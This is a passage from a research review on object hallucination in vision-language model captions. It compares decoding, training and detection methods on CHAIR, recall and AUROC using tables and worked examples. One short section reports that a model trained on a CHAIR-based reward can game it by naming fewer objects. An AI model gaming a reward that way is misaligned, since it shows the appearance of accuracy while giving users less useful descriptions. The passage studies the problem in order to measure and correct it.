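| Outside brackets | 7.63 | 17.1% | 1.30 |
| Inside brackets | 1.66 | 63.9% | 1.06 |
| Together | 9.29 | 25.5% | 2.37 |

By the ordinary count, 25.5 percent of the objects are hallucinations, practically the same as in the original model. For the 13B model, the figure is 19.3 percent, up from 16.0 percent before the training. The models still invented at least as many objects as before and only labelled some of them as guesses.

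The labels are still useful. Deleting all bracketed objects from the 7B model's descriptions would remove about 45 percent of the false objects and 9 percent of the real ones. These reductions are not far from those of Selective EOS Supervision in LLaVA-1.5-7B (58 and 8 percent), although the two experiments used different models and scores. Brackets also let readers decide whether to keep the guesses, which could help when checking a photograph for hazards, or delete them, which could suit a catalogue.

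Unlike a stopping rule, brackets can also mark a guess in the first sentence without removing the true sentences after it. But more than half of the false objects in the 7B model's descriptions had no brackets, so a reader can't assume that unbracketed text is correct.

### Choosing between possible continuations

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives the user control over precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) and recall (the share of objects in the image that are mentioned). No program can automatically check whether a free description is correct, so the method scores text with two reward models. One, trained on preference data, penalises hallucinated objects. The other combines existing networks to reward text that covers more of the objects in the image. A search uses both scores to guide what the vision-language model writes.

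In the simplest form of such a search, the model proposes several continuations and the system keeps the one with the highest weighted score. Suppose a cautious sentence scores 0.9 for precision and 0.4 for recall, and a more detailed one scores 0.6 and 0.8:

| Weight on precision | Cautious sentence | Detailed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.74 |

A user who puts 80 percent of the weight on precision gets the cautious sentence, and a user who puts 30 percent on precision gets the detailed sentence. The same vision-language model can serve both users without being changed.

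This separates coverage from willingness to guess better than a stopping rule can. A sentence that names three clearly visible objects scores well on both, so the search will choose it over a vague sentence whatever the weights. But the control depends on the accuracy of the reward models. If the precision model can't detect a small cup either, it can't distinguish a true mention from a lucky guess. As with SENTINEL's detector, choosing among candidates can't help if they all contain an error.

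The weights should also affect the description's length if stopping is one of the options. Stopping adds neither false objects nor real ones, so a high weight on precision would favour stopping early, and a high weight on recall would favour continuing for as long as new objects raise the recall model's score.

### Asking for a particular length

The most familiar setting is a request for a short or long description, but Li and colleagues found with LLaVA that a small change in the request's wording can greatly change the length. Researchers have therefore trained captioning models with an explicit length setting. A common approach is to sort the training captions into groups by length and give the model the group number along with the image. The user then picks the group at generation time.

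*CaptionSmiths* (2025) criticises this approach because users can only switch between fixed groups, the setting controls only length, and the experiments cover only a single dataset such as COCO. Different uses call for different caption styles, and training a separate model for each would be expensive, so *CaptionSmiths* proposes one model that can control the language of its captions more flexibly. Researchers now also study such control as a topic in its own right, and the *AnyCap Project* (2025) offers a framework, a dataset and a benchmark for it that extend beyond images.

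A length setting solves a different problem from hallucination and could even make the model's own stopping decision worse. In the earlier example of 100 photographs that look alike to the model, 20 training captions end after the third sentence and 80 go on to mention a cup. If the model also receives a "short" or "long" label for each caption, it can predict the end perfectly. The best EOS probability after the third sentence then changes from 20 percent to 100 percent for "short" and 0 percent for "long".

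The model would then mention a cup for all 100 photographs with the "long" setting and for none with the "short" setting. Because the label already indicates where each caption ends, training does less to teach the model to judge from the picture when it has said enough. The model would also stop after three sentences even if it could easily make out ten more objects in the photograph.

To avoid both errors, a user would have to choose a length for each photograph based on how much the model can make out in it. Someone who relies on the description because they can't see the picture can't know the right length.

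## Comparing models at equal recall: better stopping or only fewer claims

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects, without getting better at recognizing them. Even CHAIR_i falls if the model leaves out the objects it was most likely to get wrong. Many methods that reduce hallucination also reduce recall, so their improvement may come from naming fewer objects.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, pointed out that metrics counting only hallucinations give better scores to precise but uninformative descriptions. Some of the ten models they tested favoured precision over coverage. Training on such a metric makes the problem worse. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model can exploit a reward based on CHAIR by naming fewer objects, so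 their reward also counts coverage.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer and much larger model than LLaVA-1.5-7B. When a judge rewarded each caption with a single overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

Published results can make it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from saying less. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) adjusted 32 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and penalised object words whenever those heads gave little weight to the image. On 400 COCO photographs, CHAIR_i fell from 15.6 to 9.6 percent, but the captions also shrank from 61 to 30 words and recall fell from 78 to 70 percent. The training pairs encouraged shorter captions because the preferred answers were COCO's short human captions.

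Sandhu and colleagues also cut off the original model's captions at 64 tokens, which lowered its CHAIR_i to 10.7 percent. Truncation alone achieved about four fifths of the trained model's improvement. Their comparison doesn't include recall for the truncated captions, so it doesn't show whether the trained model was better than the original with shortened captions.

### Hallucination and recall fall together

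In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) checked six generation-time methods for "risk suppression", their term for avoiding errors by committing to less about the picture. VCD (Visual Contrastive Decoding) and M3ID contrast the normal prediction with a weakened one. AGLA and CAAC adjust how the model attends to the image, and CEI and AFTER change its internal activations.

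Fazli and colleagues applied each method to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), all with about 7 billion parameters. These are the COCO results for the two LLaVA models, in percent:

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIR_s | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIR_i | LLaVA-NeXT recall | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIR_s | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIR_i | LLaVA-1.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.0 | 9.1 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 14.8 | 79.6 |
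| VCD | 42.6 | 10.7 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 | 80.0 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 12.3 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 15.7 | 82.2 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 12.1 | 74.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 9.8 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 9.5 | 68.6 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 8.2 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 14.7 | 78.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 10.5 | 76.5 |

For LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_s and recall correlate at 0.73. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination correlates with Cover at 0.70. Each correlation is based on only seven points, and the first drops to about 0.47 without VCD. In the published COCO results, the correlation is stronger for the other models, at about 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP.

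VCD and M3ID also contribute to the correlation, because with either method, captions from both LLaVA models mentioned more real objects and more absent ones.

A few results don't fit the pattern. CAAC and CEI lowered LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR_s by 2 to 3 points with almost no change in recall, although CEI slightly raised CHAIR_i. On LLaVA-1.5, the same two methods lowered recall by 5 and 11 points. On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score from 7.4 to 6.4 percent and raised Cover from 48.7 to 51.4 percent. However, AFTER learned part of its adjustment from AMBER data, so one would expect it to do best on this benchmark.

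If the methods improved a model's perception, they should also help on other visual tasks. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMStar, which has 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at the image. Only two of the 18 combinations of method and model improved fine-grained perception by more than one point, and most made it worse. That category has 250 questions, so a change of a few points could be chance, but a general improvement in perception should have raised the score more often.

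Captions can contain fewer hallucinated objects without losing recall. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, LLaVA-1.5-7B proposed 30 candidates for each sentence, and two outside reward models chose among them. With a quarter of the weight on precision, CHAIR_i was 7.7 percent and recall was 81.6 percent, compared with 15.1 percent and 81.3 percent for greedy decoding. The reward models added their own visual information, so this doesn't show that LLaVA could have made the same choices alone.

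A correlation across methods also can't show how much of one method's gain comes from describing less. Measuring that requires comparing the method with a version of the original model that describes equally little.

### Comparing at equal length

The simplest way to control for how much two models describe is to compare their descriptions at the same number of words. Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed a method for this, called LeHaCE, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024). They gave 12 models 25 differently worded requests to describe the same 256 COCO photographs. For each request, they measured the average description length and the hallucination rate, which rose roughly linearly with length.

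LeHaCE fits that line for each model and reads off the hallucination rate at any chosen length $\ell$:

$$\text{rate}(\ell) = \beta \ell + \alpha$$

The slope $\beta$ serves as a second score, since it measures how quickly a model gets worse as it writes more. For CHAIR_i in percent, the line was $0.054\,\ell + 6.1$ for LLaVA and $0.138\,\ell - 0.4$ for InstructBLIP, which gives:

| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words |
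|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.4 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 10.6 |

InstructBLIP is much better in short descriptions, but the lines cross at about 78 words, which a comparison at a single length would miss. LeHaCE's scores also depend less on the choice of requests than a plain average does, as long as the line is fitted to at least five requests.

Descriptions of equal length can still differ in coverage. A model would get a low hallucination rate at 80 words under LeHaCE even if it named only two objects and filled the rest with remarks about the mood of the scene.

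### The stopping curve

Lee therefore compares models at equal recall, testing four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B (RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO). All four hallucinate less than the original but have lower recall.

Lee lowers the original model's recall to match the trained model's by using an EOS bias to make it stop earlier. Each bias value gives one pair of recall and hallucination rate, and these pairs form the stopping curve. A trained model on the curve has no advantage over cutting the original's descriptions short, while one below it hallucinates less than the original at the same recall.

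Tracing the curve seems to require a new set of captions for every bias, but under greedy decoding one set is enough. Let $\ell_t(\text{EOS})$ be the logarithm of the EOS token's probability at step $t$ without any bias, and let $m_t$ be the same for the most probable other token. With a bias $b$, the caption ends at the first step where

$$\ell_t(\text{EOS}) + b \geq m_t$$

The bias doesn't change the text before the step where it ends the caption, so we can generate each caption once, store the gap $m_t - \ell_t(\text{EOS})$ at every step, and then calculate where each bias would have ended it.

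Here are the gaps in an invented caption of five sentences:

| End of sentence | Gap | Biases that end the caption here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 or more |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 to just under 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | none |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 to just under 2.5 |
| 5 | below 0 | 0 to just under 0.8 |

No bias ends this caption after the third sentence, because any bias large enough to do so would already have ended it after the second. The same method works for negative biases if the original run uses the most negative one. Lee checked the calculation by generating captions for 16 photographs directly at five positive biases, and every caption matched the calculated one. The method does not work with random sampling, so each bias then needs its own run.

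Lee chooses the bias on half of the photographs and compares the models on the other half, then swaps the halves, repeating this for five random splits. If the same photographs were used for both steps, the bias would also fit their chance variation.

### How much of the gain earlier stopping reproduces

The stopping share expresses the result as a single number. If $H_0$ is the original model's hallucination rate, $H$ the trained model's, and $S_0(R)$ the value of the stopping curve at the trained model's recall $R$, then

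$$s = 1 - \frac{S_0(R) - H}{H_0 - H}$$

On 500 COCO photographs, the original model has a CHAIR_i of 14.39 percent and RLAIF-V has 3.39 percent, an improvement of 11.00 points. When the original model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIR_i is about 7.65 percent, still 4.26 points higher than RLAIF-V's. The stopping share, meaning the fraction of the improvement that stopping early reproduces, is therefore $1 - 4.26/11.00$, or 61 percent.

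The table shows results for all four models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Gains are in percentage points of CHAIR_i on the first set of photographs, and shares are in percent. The second set is 500 other COCO photographs.

| Model | Total gain | Gain left at equal recall | Share, first set | Share, second set | Share, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61 | 58 | 20 |
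| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77 | 61 | 64 |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86 | 74 | 103 |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | 164 | 74 | 115 |

For the first three models, earlier stopping reproduces 58 to 86 percent of the COCO gain without training. On the second set, the part of the gain that earlier stopping did not reproduce was 4.99 points for RLAIF-V, 4.61 for CHAIR-DPO and 2.46 for CSR, and all three intervals lie above zero.

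HA-DPO's share on the first set has an interval from −432 to 897 percent, so the estimate is useless. The formula divides by the total gain, which is only 2.32 points for this model and can be close to zero in a slightly different sample of photographs. The gain left at equal recall doesn't have this problem, and for HA-DPO it is indistinguishable from zero on both sets.

On AMBER, the models differ much more. RLAIF-V's Cover was only 1.8 points below the original model's. Stopping the original slightly earlier to match that Cover reproduced just a fifth of RLAIF-V's gain, so most of the gain on this benchmark must come from something else. CSR's Cover was 6.7 points below the original's, and the original did just as well as CSR when it stopped early enough to match CSR's Cover.

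### The same recall in fewer words

Lee also matched the models by length, and the result was very different. With the same EOS bias method but an equal number of words, the original model reproduced only 0 to 24 percent of the gains. The captions themselves explain why (hallucination and recall in percent, the other columns per caption):

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Recall | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Words | Object mentions |
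|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 14.4 | 47.2 | 90 | 7.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4 | 3.4 | 14.8 | 93 | 5.5 |
| Original at that recall | 67.9 | 7.7 | 22.4 | 52 | 4.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 78 | 5.9 |
| Original at that recall | 65.0 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 48 | 4.2 |
| CSR | 66.0 | 5.5 | 21.0 | 75 | 6.2 |
| Original at that recall | 66.2 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 49 | 4.3 |
| HA-DPO | 76.2 | 12.1 | 38.6 | 84 | 7.2 |
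| Original at that recall | 76.4 | 10.6 | 34.6 | 67 | 5.8 |

RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, so comparing the two at equal length doesn't reveal that RLAIF-V names fewer different kinds of object per caption (2.2, compared with 3.2 for the original). The comparison makes the whole gain look like better accuracy, even though much of it comes with a loss of coverage.

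The table also shows that the stopping share doesn't describe what training did to these models. A share of 61 percent means only that stopping earlier would have achieved 61 percent of the gain with the same loss of recall. RLAIF-V named fewer objects, but it didn't learn to stop after 52 words. When Lee ran it on the original model's captions, its log probability of EOS at the ends of sentences was lower by 9.5, making EOS more than 10,000 times less likely there.

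CHAIR_i is the share of object mentions that are false, so repeating real objects lowers it. At equal recall, the trained models mention objects more often than the shortened originals do, which may account for some of their remaining gain. Multiplying CHAIR_i by the number of mentions gives the number of false mentions per caption, which doesn't fall when a model repeats real objects. RLAIF-V makes about 0.19 false mentions per caption and the shortened original about 0.35, so RLAIF-V's advantage is real. CHAIR-DPO makes 0.23, against 0.26 for the shortened original. CSR makes more false mentions than the shortened original (0.34 against 0.29), and its CHAIR_s is no better. Its remaining CHAIR_i gain on the first set seems to come from repeating real objects.

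All four models look worse when scored by an F1 that counts each object once. None improved significantly on the original, and CSR did significantly worse on the second set. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a user who cares mostly about avoiding false statements would still prefer RLAIF-V. Comparing models at equal recall avoids having to choose a weighting.

### Letting the trained models write longer

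If a trained model differed from the original only by a constant EOS bias, subtracting that bias would bring back the original captions and all of the lost recall. Lee tested this by giving the trained models negative biases of up to −10 and allowing captions of up to 512 tokens. These are the COCO results at the highest recall each model reached while fewer than 5 percent of its captions hit that limit:

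| Model | Words before | Words after | Lost recall recovered | Added object mentions | New categories among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 | 98 | 2% | 93 | 6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 | 117 | 9% | 989 | 38 |
| CSR | 75 | 90 | 4% | 529 | 19 |

Between 94 and 96 percent of the added mentions repeated a category the caption had already named. For instance, RLAIF-V extended a wedding caption with a sentence about the bride and groom sharing a lovely moment over their cake. On AMBER, the three models recovered somewhat more of the lost coverage, between 8 and 24 percent.

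HA-DPO had lost only 4.5 points of recall, and it recovered 58 percent of that loss before the limit became a problem. It matched the original model's recall only with a bias at which 61 percent of its captions reached the limit.

The result is clearest for CHAIR-DPO, whose captions grew by half but named few new objects. RLAIF-V's captions grew by only five words, so the test gave it little room to add objects. Forcing a model to continue can also cause repetition even when the model could describe more, as Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva found when they blocked the EOS token. The trained models may therefore still be able to name the missing objects, even though making them stop later doesn't get them to do so.

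This makes it unlikely that the three models lost recall by stopping too early. Throughout the caption, they seem to have become less likely to name objects, which is consistent with training that did little to reward completeness.

### Does the remaining gain depend on the picture?

A model can avoid mentioning objects that aren't in the image by checking the image or by learning which kinds of statement are usually risky. Lee tried to separate these two explanations by taking the original model's captions and measuring how much training changed the log probability of each object word. RLAIF-V lowered it by an average of 2.7 for real objects and 6.9 for hallucinated ones, a difference of 4.2.

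Lee then replaced the photograph with a different one but kept the caption. For RLAIF-V, the difference shrank to 0.85, so it depends mostly on the image. For CHAIR-DPO, the difference was 0.52 with either photograph, so training made hallucinated words slightly less likely than real ones for reasons unrelated to the image, perhaps their position in the caption or how often such objects are absent. CSR and HA-DPO showed no positive dependence on the image either.

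RLAIF-V also lowered the log-probability of real objects by 2.7, making them about 15 times less likely at the points where the original model named them. This helps explain the lost recall.

RLAIF-V did worse than the original model on POPE's yes/no questions. With absent objects picked at random, its accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for the original, because it answered yes less often. When Lee shifted the original model's threshold so that it answered yes as often as each trained model, its accuracy was within 0.8 points of that model's on all versions of the test. So even the model with the largest gain in descriptions doesn't seem to have become better at recognising objects when asked.

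### Adding the missing objects back

The original model's captions name almost half of the real categories that the trained models leave out, so Lee uses them to restore missing categories. The candidates are the categories that only the original caption names. Lee scores each one by the log probability that the original model gave to the first token of its first mention. If the score is above a threshold, the method adds the sentence "There is also a handbag in the image", with the object's name in place of "handbag".

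Lee set the thresholds on the first set of photographs, aiming for the original model's recall, and applied them unchanged to the second. For CHAIR-DPO, the threshold of −1.71 corresponds to a probability of 18 percent. The hallucination rate in this table counts each category once per caption, so it is higher than CHAIR_i (all in percent):

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination rate after | Added categories that were correct |
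|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 | 79.2 | 8.4 | 21.6 | 44.8 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 | 79.5 | 7.6 | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| CSR | 64.7 | 79.7 | 12.2 | 25.8 | 44.6 |
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1 | | 26.9 | | |

Recall came within one point of the original's in all three cases, and the hallucination rate stayed lower than the original's. Yet more than half of the added categories were wrong. The published rates imply that RLAIF-V's 500 captions named about 1,130 categories, of which 95 were absent from the image. Restoration added 444 more, about 199 of them correct and 245 wrong. In total, 340 of about 1,570 categories were wrong, or 21.6 percent. The combined captions have a lower hallucination rate than the original's only because RLAIF-V's part was so accurate.

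The original model's confidence is a useful but weak guide to which candidates to add. Adding candidates at random instead, until recall was about the same, gave a hallucination rate 1.6 to 3.8 points higher. But the confidence ranks a randomly picked real candidate above a randomly picked absent one only 68 to 69 percent of the time, and only slightly more often than chance when the model is given a different photograph.

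The stopping curve is a harder baseline to beat than the unmodified original because the restored captions still have slightly lower recall. Near full recall, restoration beat the curve by 3.1 points for RLAIF-V, but not clearly for CHAIR-DPO or CSR. With a stricter threshold that aimed to recover half of the lost recall, restoration beat the curve by 5.4 points for RLAIF-V and 4.4 for CHAIR-DPO. Combining the original with CHAIR-DPO or CSR therefore helps little when a user wants all of the original's coverage, but helps more when the user accepts somewhat less.

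### Other methods against the same curve

The published points on the stopping curve also allow a rough check of methods that Lee did not test. The experiments by Fazli and colleagues used the same model, request and token limit, though a different sample of 500 COCO photographs. The last row is reward-guided decoding with all the weight on precision:

| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Recall | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Nearest curve point: recall | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
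|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEI | 68.6 | 9.5 | 31.0 | 67.9 | 7.7 | 22.4 |
| CAAC | 74.4 | 12.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |
| AFTER | 76.5 | 10.5 | 39.6 | 76.4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 76.0 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |

CEI and CAAC did worse than the original model would have done by stopping earlier. AFTER did about as well as stopping earlier on CHAIR_i but worse on CHAIR_s. The differences between samples are probably too small to reverse the result for CEI. Reward-guided decoding did far better than stopping earlier, as one might expect, since it uses other models.

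Selective EOS Supervision also seems to do better than the EOS-bias curve. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, training on the full instruction data lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall by 2.8 points and its CHAIR_i by 4.1 points. An EOS bias that lowered recall by the same amount would lower CHAIR_i by only about 2.5 points, based on interpolation between Lee's published values. The original model's recall differs by more than three points between the two experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. It does agree with the rough comparison on AMBER, where changing the loss also gave a larger improvement than a constant bias.

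### What equal recall leaves open

The stopping curve covers only one way to make the original model say less, and it is not always the best way. When Lee asked the model for a brief description, the captions averaged 74 words on COCO. Their CHAIR_i was 11.5 percent at a recall of 79.0 percent, compared with 13.2 percent on the curve at the same recall. That difference could be chance, but on AMBER the brief request was significantly better than the curve. So a trained model that beats the curve might still not beat a well-chosen prompt.

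Two models with equal recall can also name different objects. One might mention the large, obvious objects, while the other might miss some of those but find smaller ones. A constant EOS bias keeps whatever the original model mentions first, which is usually the main subject. Comparing recall separately for large and small objects would show whether a trained model finds more of the small, difficult ones.

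All of Lee's results come from one base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding and one prompt asking for a detailed description. The two COCO sets share no photographs but come from the same collection, so their agreement rules out little beyond a lucky sample. The share could be quite different for larger or newer models. *ClaimDiff-RL* shows that a model such as Qwen3-VL-32B can also learn to avoid errors by leaving things out, but it doesn't include a stopping curve.

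The comparison also counts only whether a caption names an object. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's captions are about 40 words longer than the shortened originals. If the extra words correctly describe colours, positions and actions, recall understates how useful RLAIF-V is. But they may also contain errors that CHAIR can't detect. Checking every statement in the captions, as Yanuka and colleagues did for KnowAda, would show whether the extra words are accurate.

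## Whether a model can recognise the limits of its own perception

To stop at the limit of its perception, a model must have an internal signal of how doubtful a detail is, let that signal influence what it writes, and use it to choose a good place to end the description. A model can have the signal without using it. Even a model that used the signal perfectly might have no good place to stop if the details it can make out are mixed in with those it can't.

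### Asking a model about its own caption

Wang and Lai designed CLOSE to check each object while the model is still writing. When an object category first appears in a caption, CLOSE interrupts the text and gives the same model only the image and a question such as "Is there a handbag in this image?". It then compares the total probability of all spellings of "yes" with that of all spellings of "no" to get a yes probability between 0 and 1.

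Before using the answers to change anything, Wang and Lai measured how well the answers separate real objects from hallucinated ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked real object gets a higher yes probability than a randomly picked hallucinated one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Model | Images | AUROC | Share of its own hallucinations the model denies |
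|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 0.90 | 62% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 0.94 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | COCO | 0.94 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AMBER | 0.95 | 44% |

So both models' descriptions include many objects that the same models would say are absent if asked directly. The tested models wrongly answered "no" for only 1 to 9 percent of the objects that were present, so caution alone does not explain these answers.

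The probability a model gives to a word while writing it is a much weaker signal. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a different sample of COCO photographs, this probability had an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.67 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The earlier text is an obvious possible cause of these hallucinations, since the separate question leaves it out. To test this, Wang and Lai repeated the question after the original request and the caption written so far. Only 14 to 24 percent of the denials changed to a yes, so the model still rejected most of the hallucinated objects when the same text was in its context. This is some evidence against accumulated text as the main cause, although the format of the exchange also changed.

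I suspect the decoder never has to make this judgment while writing. A yes/no question lets it reject the object, but a half-written sentence such as "There is also a" needs a noun.

For the other 38 to 56 percent of its hallucinations, the model still answers yes, with probabilities that overlap those of real objects. Its activations hold some further information about these cases. CLOSE includes a linear probe that learns from unlabelled images, using four rough signs of hallucination:

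- The activation for the word barely changes when a grey image replaces the photograph.
- The activation is unlike those for objects in other captions.
- The model's state has moved away from the image since the caption began.
- The model is undecided about the next word.

The probe learns to distinguish the most suspicious eighth of the mentions, treated as hallucinated, from the least suspicious half, treated as real. Among objects that the model's answers mark as visible, the probe placed 68 to 82 percent of the hallucinated ones in the riskiest 35 percent of all mentions, compared with 17 to 29 percent of the real ones. Combining the probe with the answers raised the AUROC to between 0.92 and 0.96.

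### Detectors that mostly measure position

Other detectors skip the question and use only internal signals, often attention to the image. Their scores can be misleading because hallucinations come late in a caption and attention to the image falls as the caption grows. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined this in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO photographs. Real objects received more attention than hallucinated ones when averaged over whole captions, but at most individual positions the hallucinated objects received as much or more.

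Invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Attention, early | Attention, late | Share mentioned early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones both early and late in a caption, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also skews the comparison, because a model attends more to the image when it first names an object, and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

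Their method, HaloProbe, estimates the two kinds of evidence separately. One classifier learns from attention and the decoder's confidence, on data balanced so that position and repetition no longer predict the answer. It outputs $f$, the probability that an object is real. Another learns from position and repetition alone, on the natural data, and outputs $g$. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

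Suppose the internal evidence is unfavourable, with $f = 0.2$. An object mentioned early in a caption, where $g$ might be 0.95, is still probably real ($p = 0.83$), but one mentioned late, where $g$ might be 0.65, probably is not ($p = 0.32$).

In tests by Chen and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an object's position in the caption was almost as good a detector on its own (AUROC 0.83) as the best of the seven detectors they compared (0.84). They also studied two attention-based detectors in the 13B version, comparing the effect of removing the sentences before an object with the effect of replacing them with neutral text that kept the object's position. By this comparison, position accounted for 93 and 98 percent of the change in the two detectors' scores. Both detectors also worked almost as well when the model received a blank image with the original caption, so they can't have been relying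 on the image.

CLOSE avoids the most direct form of this problem by leaving the caption out of its question, so the model can't tell where in the caption the object appeared. The difference between position and the model's own answers is especially large in Qwen3-VL-8B, where position has an AUROC of 0.74 and the answers have an AUROC of 0.94.

### Leaving out objects the model denies

CLOSE needs a threshold to use the signal during writing. The same yes probability means different things in different models, so refusing 35 percent of object mentions takes a threshold of 0.75 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 in Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE therefore ranks each object's risk against that of objects from earlier images and refuses the riskiest ones, up to a chosen share of all objects. This controls how much the model leaves out but doesn't control how many of the remaining objects are wrong.

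When CLOSE refuses an object, it deletes the text back to that word, bans the object's names and lets the model continue. If the same sentence keeps causing refusals, CLOSE removes more of it and eventually the whole sentence.

The stopping curve provides a rough comparison with ending the caption earlier. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about the same in both COCO experiments, with 80 percent recall and a CHAIR_i of 14 percent, although the photographs differed. In the table, "answers only" means CLOSE without the probe.

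| Method | Recall | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping earlier with an EOS bias | 76.4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |
| Refusing 20% of objects, answers only | 76.4 | 7.8 | 30.6 |
| Refusing 20% of objects, full CLOSE | 77.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Stopping earlier with a larger EOS bias | 65.0 | 6.3 | 18.6 |
| Refusing 40% of objects, full CLOSE | 63.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 |

At the same recall, leaving out objects gave lower CHAIR scores than stopping early, even when the choice of objects relied only on the model's own answers. CLOSE keeps captions long, so repeated mentions of real objects may explain part of the gap in CHAIR_i. The smaller advantage in CHAIR_s at the 20 percent setting could be partly due to chance. At the 40 percent setting, the advantage is too large for either explanation.

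Qwen3-VL-8B could avoid most of its counted hallucinations without stopping much earlier. Refusing 20 percent of objects reduced them from 313 to 67, excluding errors by the scoring script. Across 500 captions, the number of real objects fell only from 1,212 to 1,173, and the average length fell from 402 tokens to 400.

Those counts overstate CLOSE's benefit, however, because it checks exactly the object classes that the benchmark scores. When CLOSE rejects a word, the model may substitute another unsupported object that neither CLOSE nor the benchmark covers. On 500 AMBER images, judges found that errors outside the benchmark's vocabulary rose from 153 to 210, while errors within it disappeared, so the total fell from 312 to 210. When CLOSE used a much larger vocabulary, the total fell to 9, but the captions lost 24 percent of their real objects.

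Models also refer to banned objects by misspellings or related words. After CLOSE banned "bowl", LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote that a refrigerator contained "bowels". CLOSE needs a table of these variants to catch them.

### When stopping is enough

A small model of the choice, purely as an illustration, makes the difference between stopping and leaving things out clearer. Suppose each possible detail has a probability $p$ of being true, a true detail is worth 1 point and a false one costs $c$ points. Including the detail adds $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

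$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The writer should include every detail above this threshold and no others. If a false detail costs 2 points, the threshold is about 0.67.

Now suppose a model would mention a dog ($p = 0.95$), a frisbee (0.9), a handbag (0.4) and a car (0.85), in that order. These are the expected results:

| Description | True details | False details | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the handbag | 1.85 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
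| Mention all four | 3.10 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Leave out only the handbag | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

Stopping before the handbag avoids the likely error but also omits the car, which the model can probably see. If the car came before the handbag, stopping would work as well as leaving out only the handbag. Stopping is therefore best only if every detail above the confidence threshold comes before every detail below it. Listing details in decreasing order of confidence guarantees this for any threshold.

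If a false detail loses only 1 point, stopping before the handbag becomes the worst of the three options, scoring 1.7 points compared with 2.2 for mentioning everything. A good stopping rule would then have to let the model mention the handbag so that it can go on to mention the car. To do that, the rule has to take into account all the details that would follow, not just the next one.

Real captions are more complicated, because stopping can't keep a good detail and drop a bad one in the same sentence, and removing one hallucination tends to make later ones less common.

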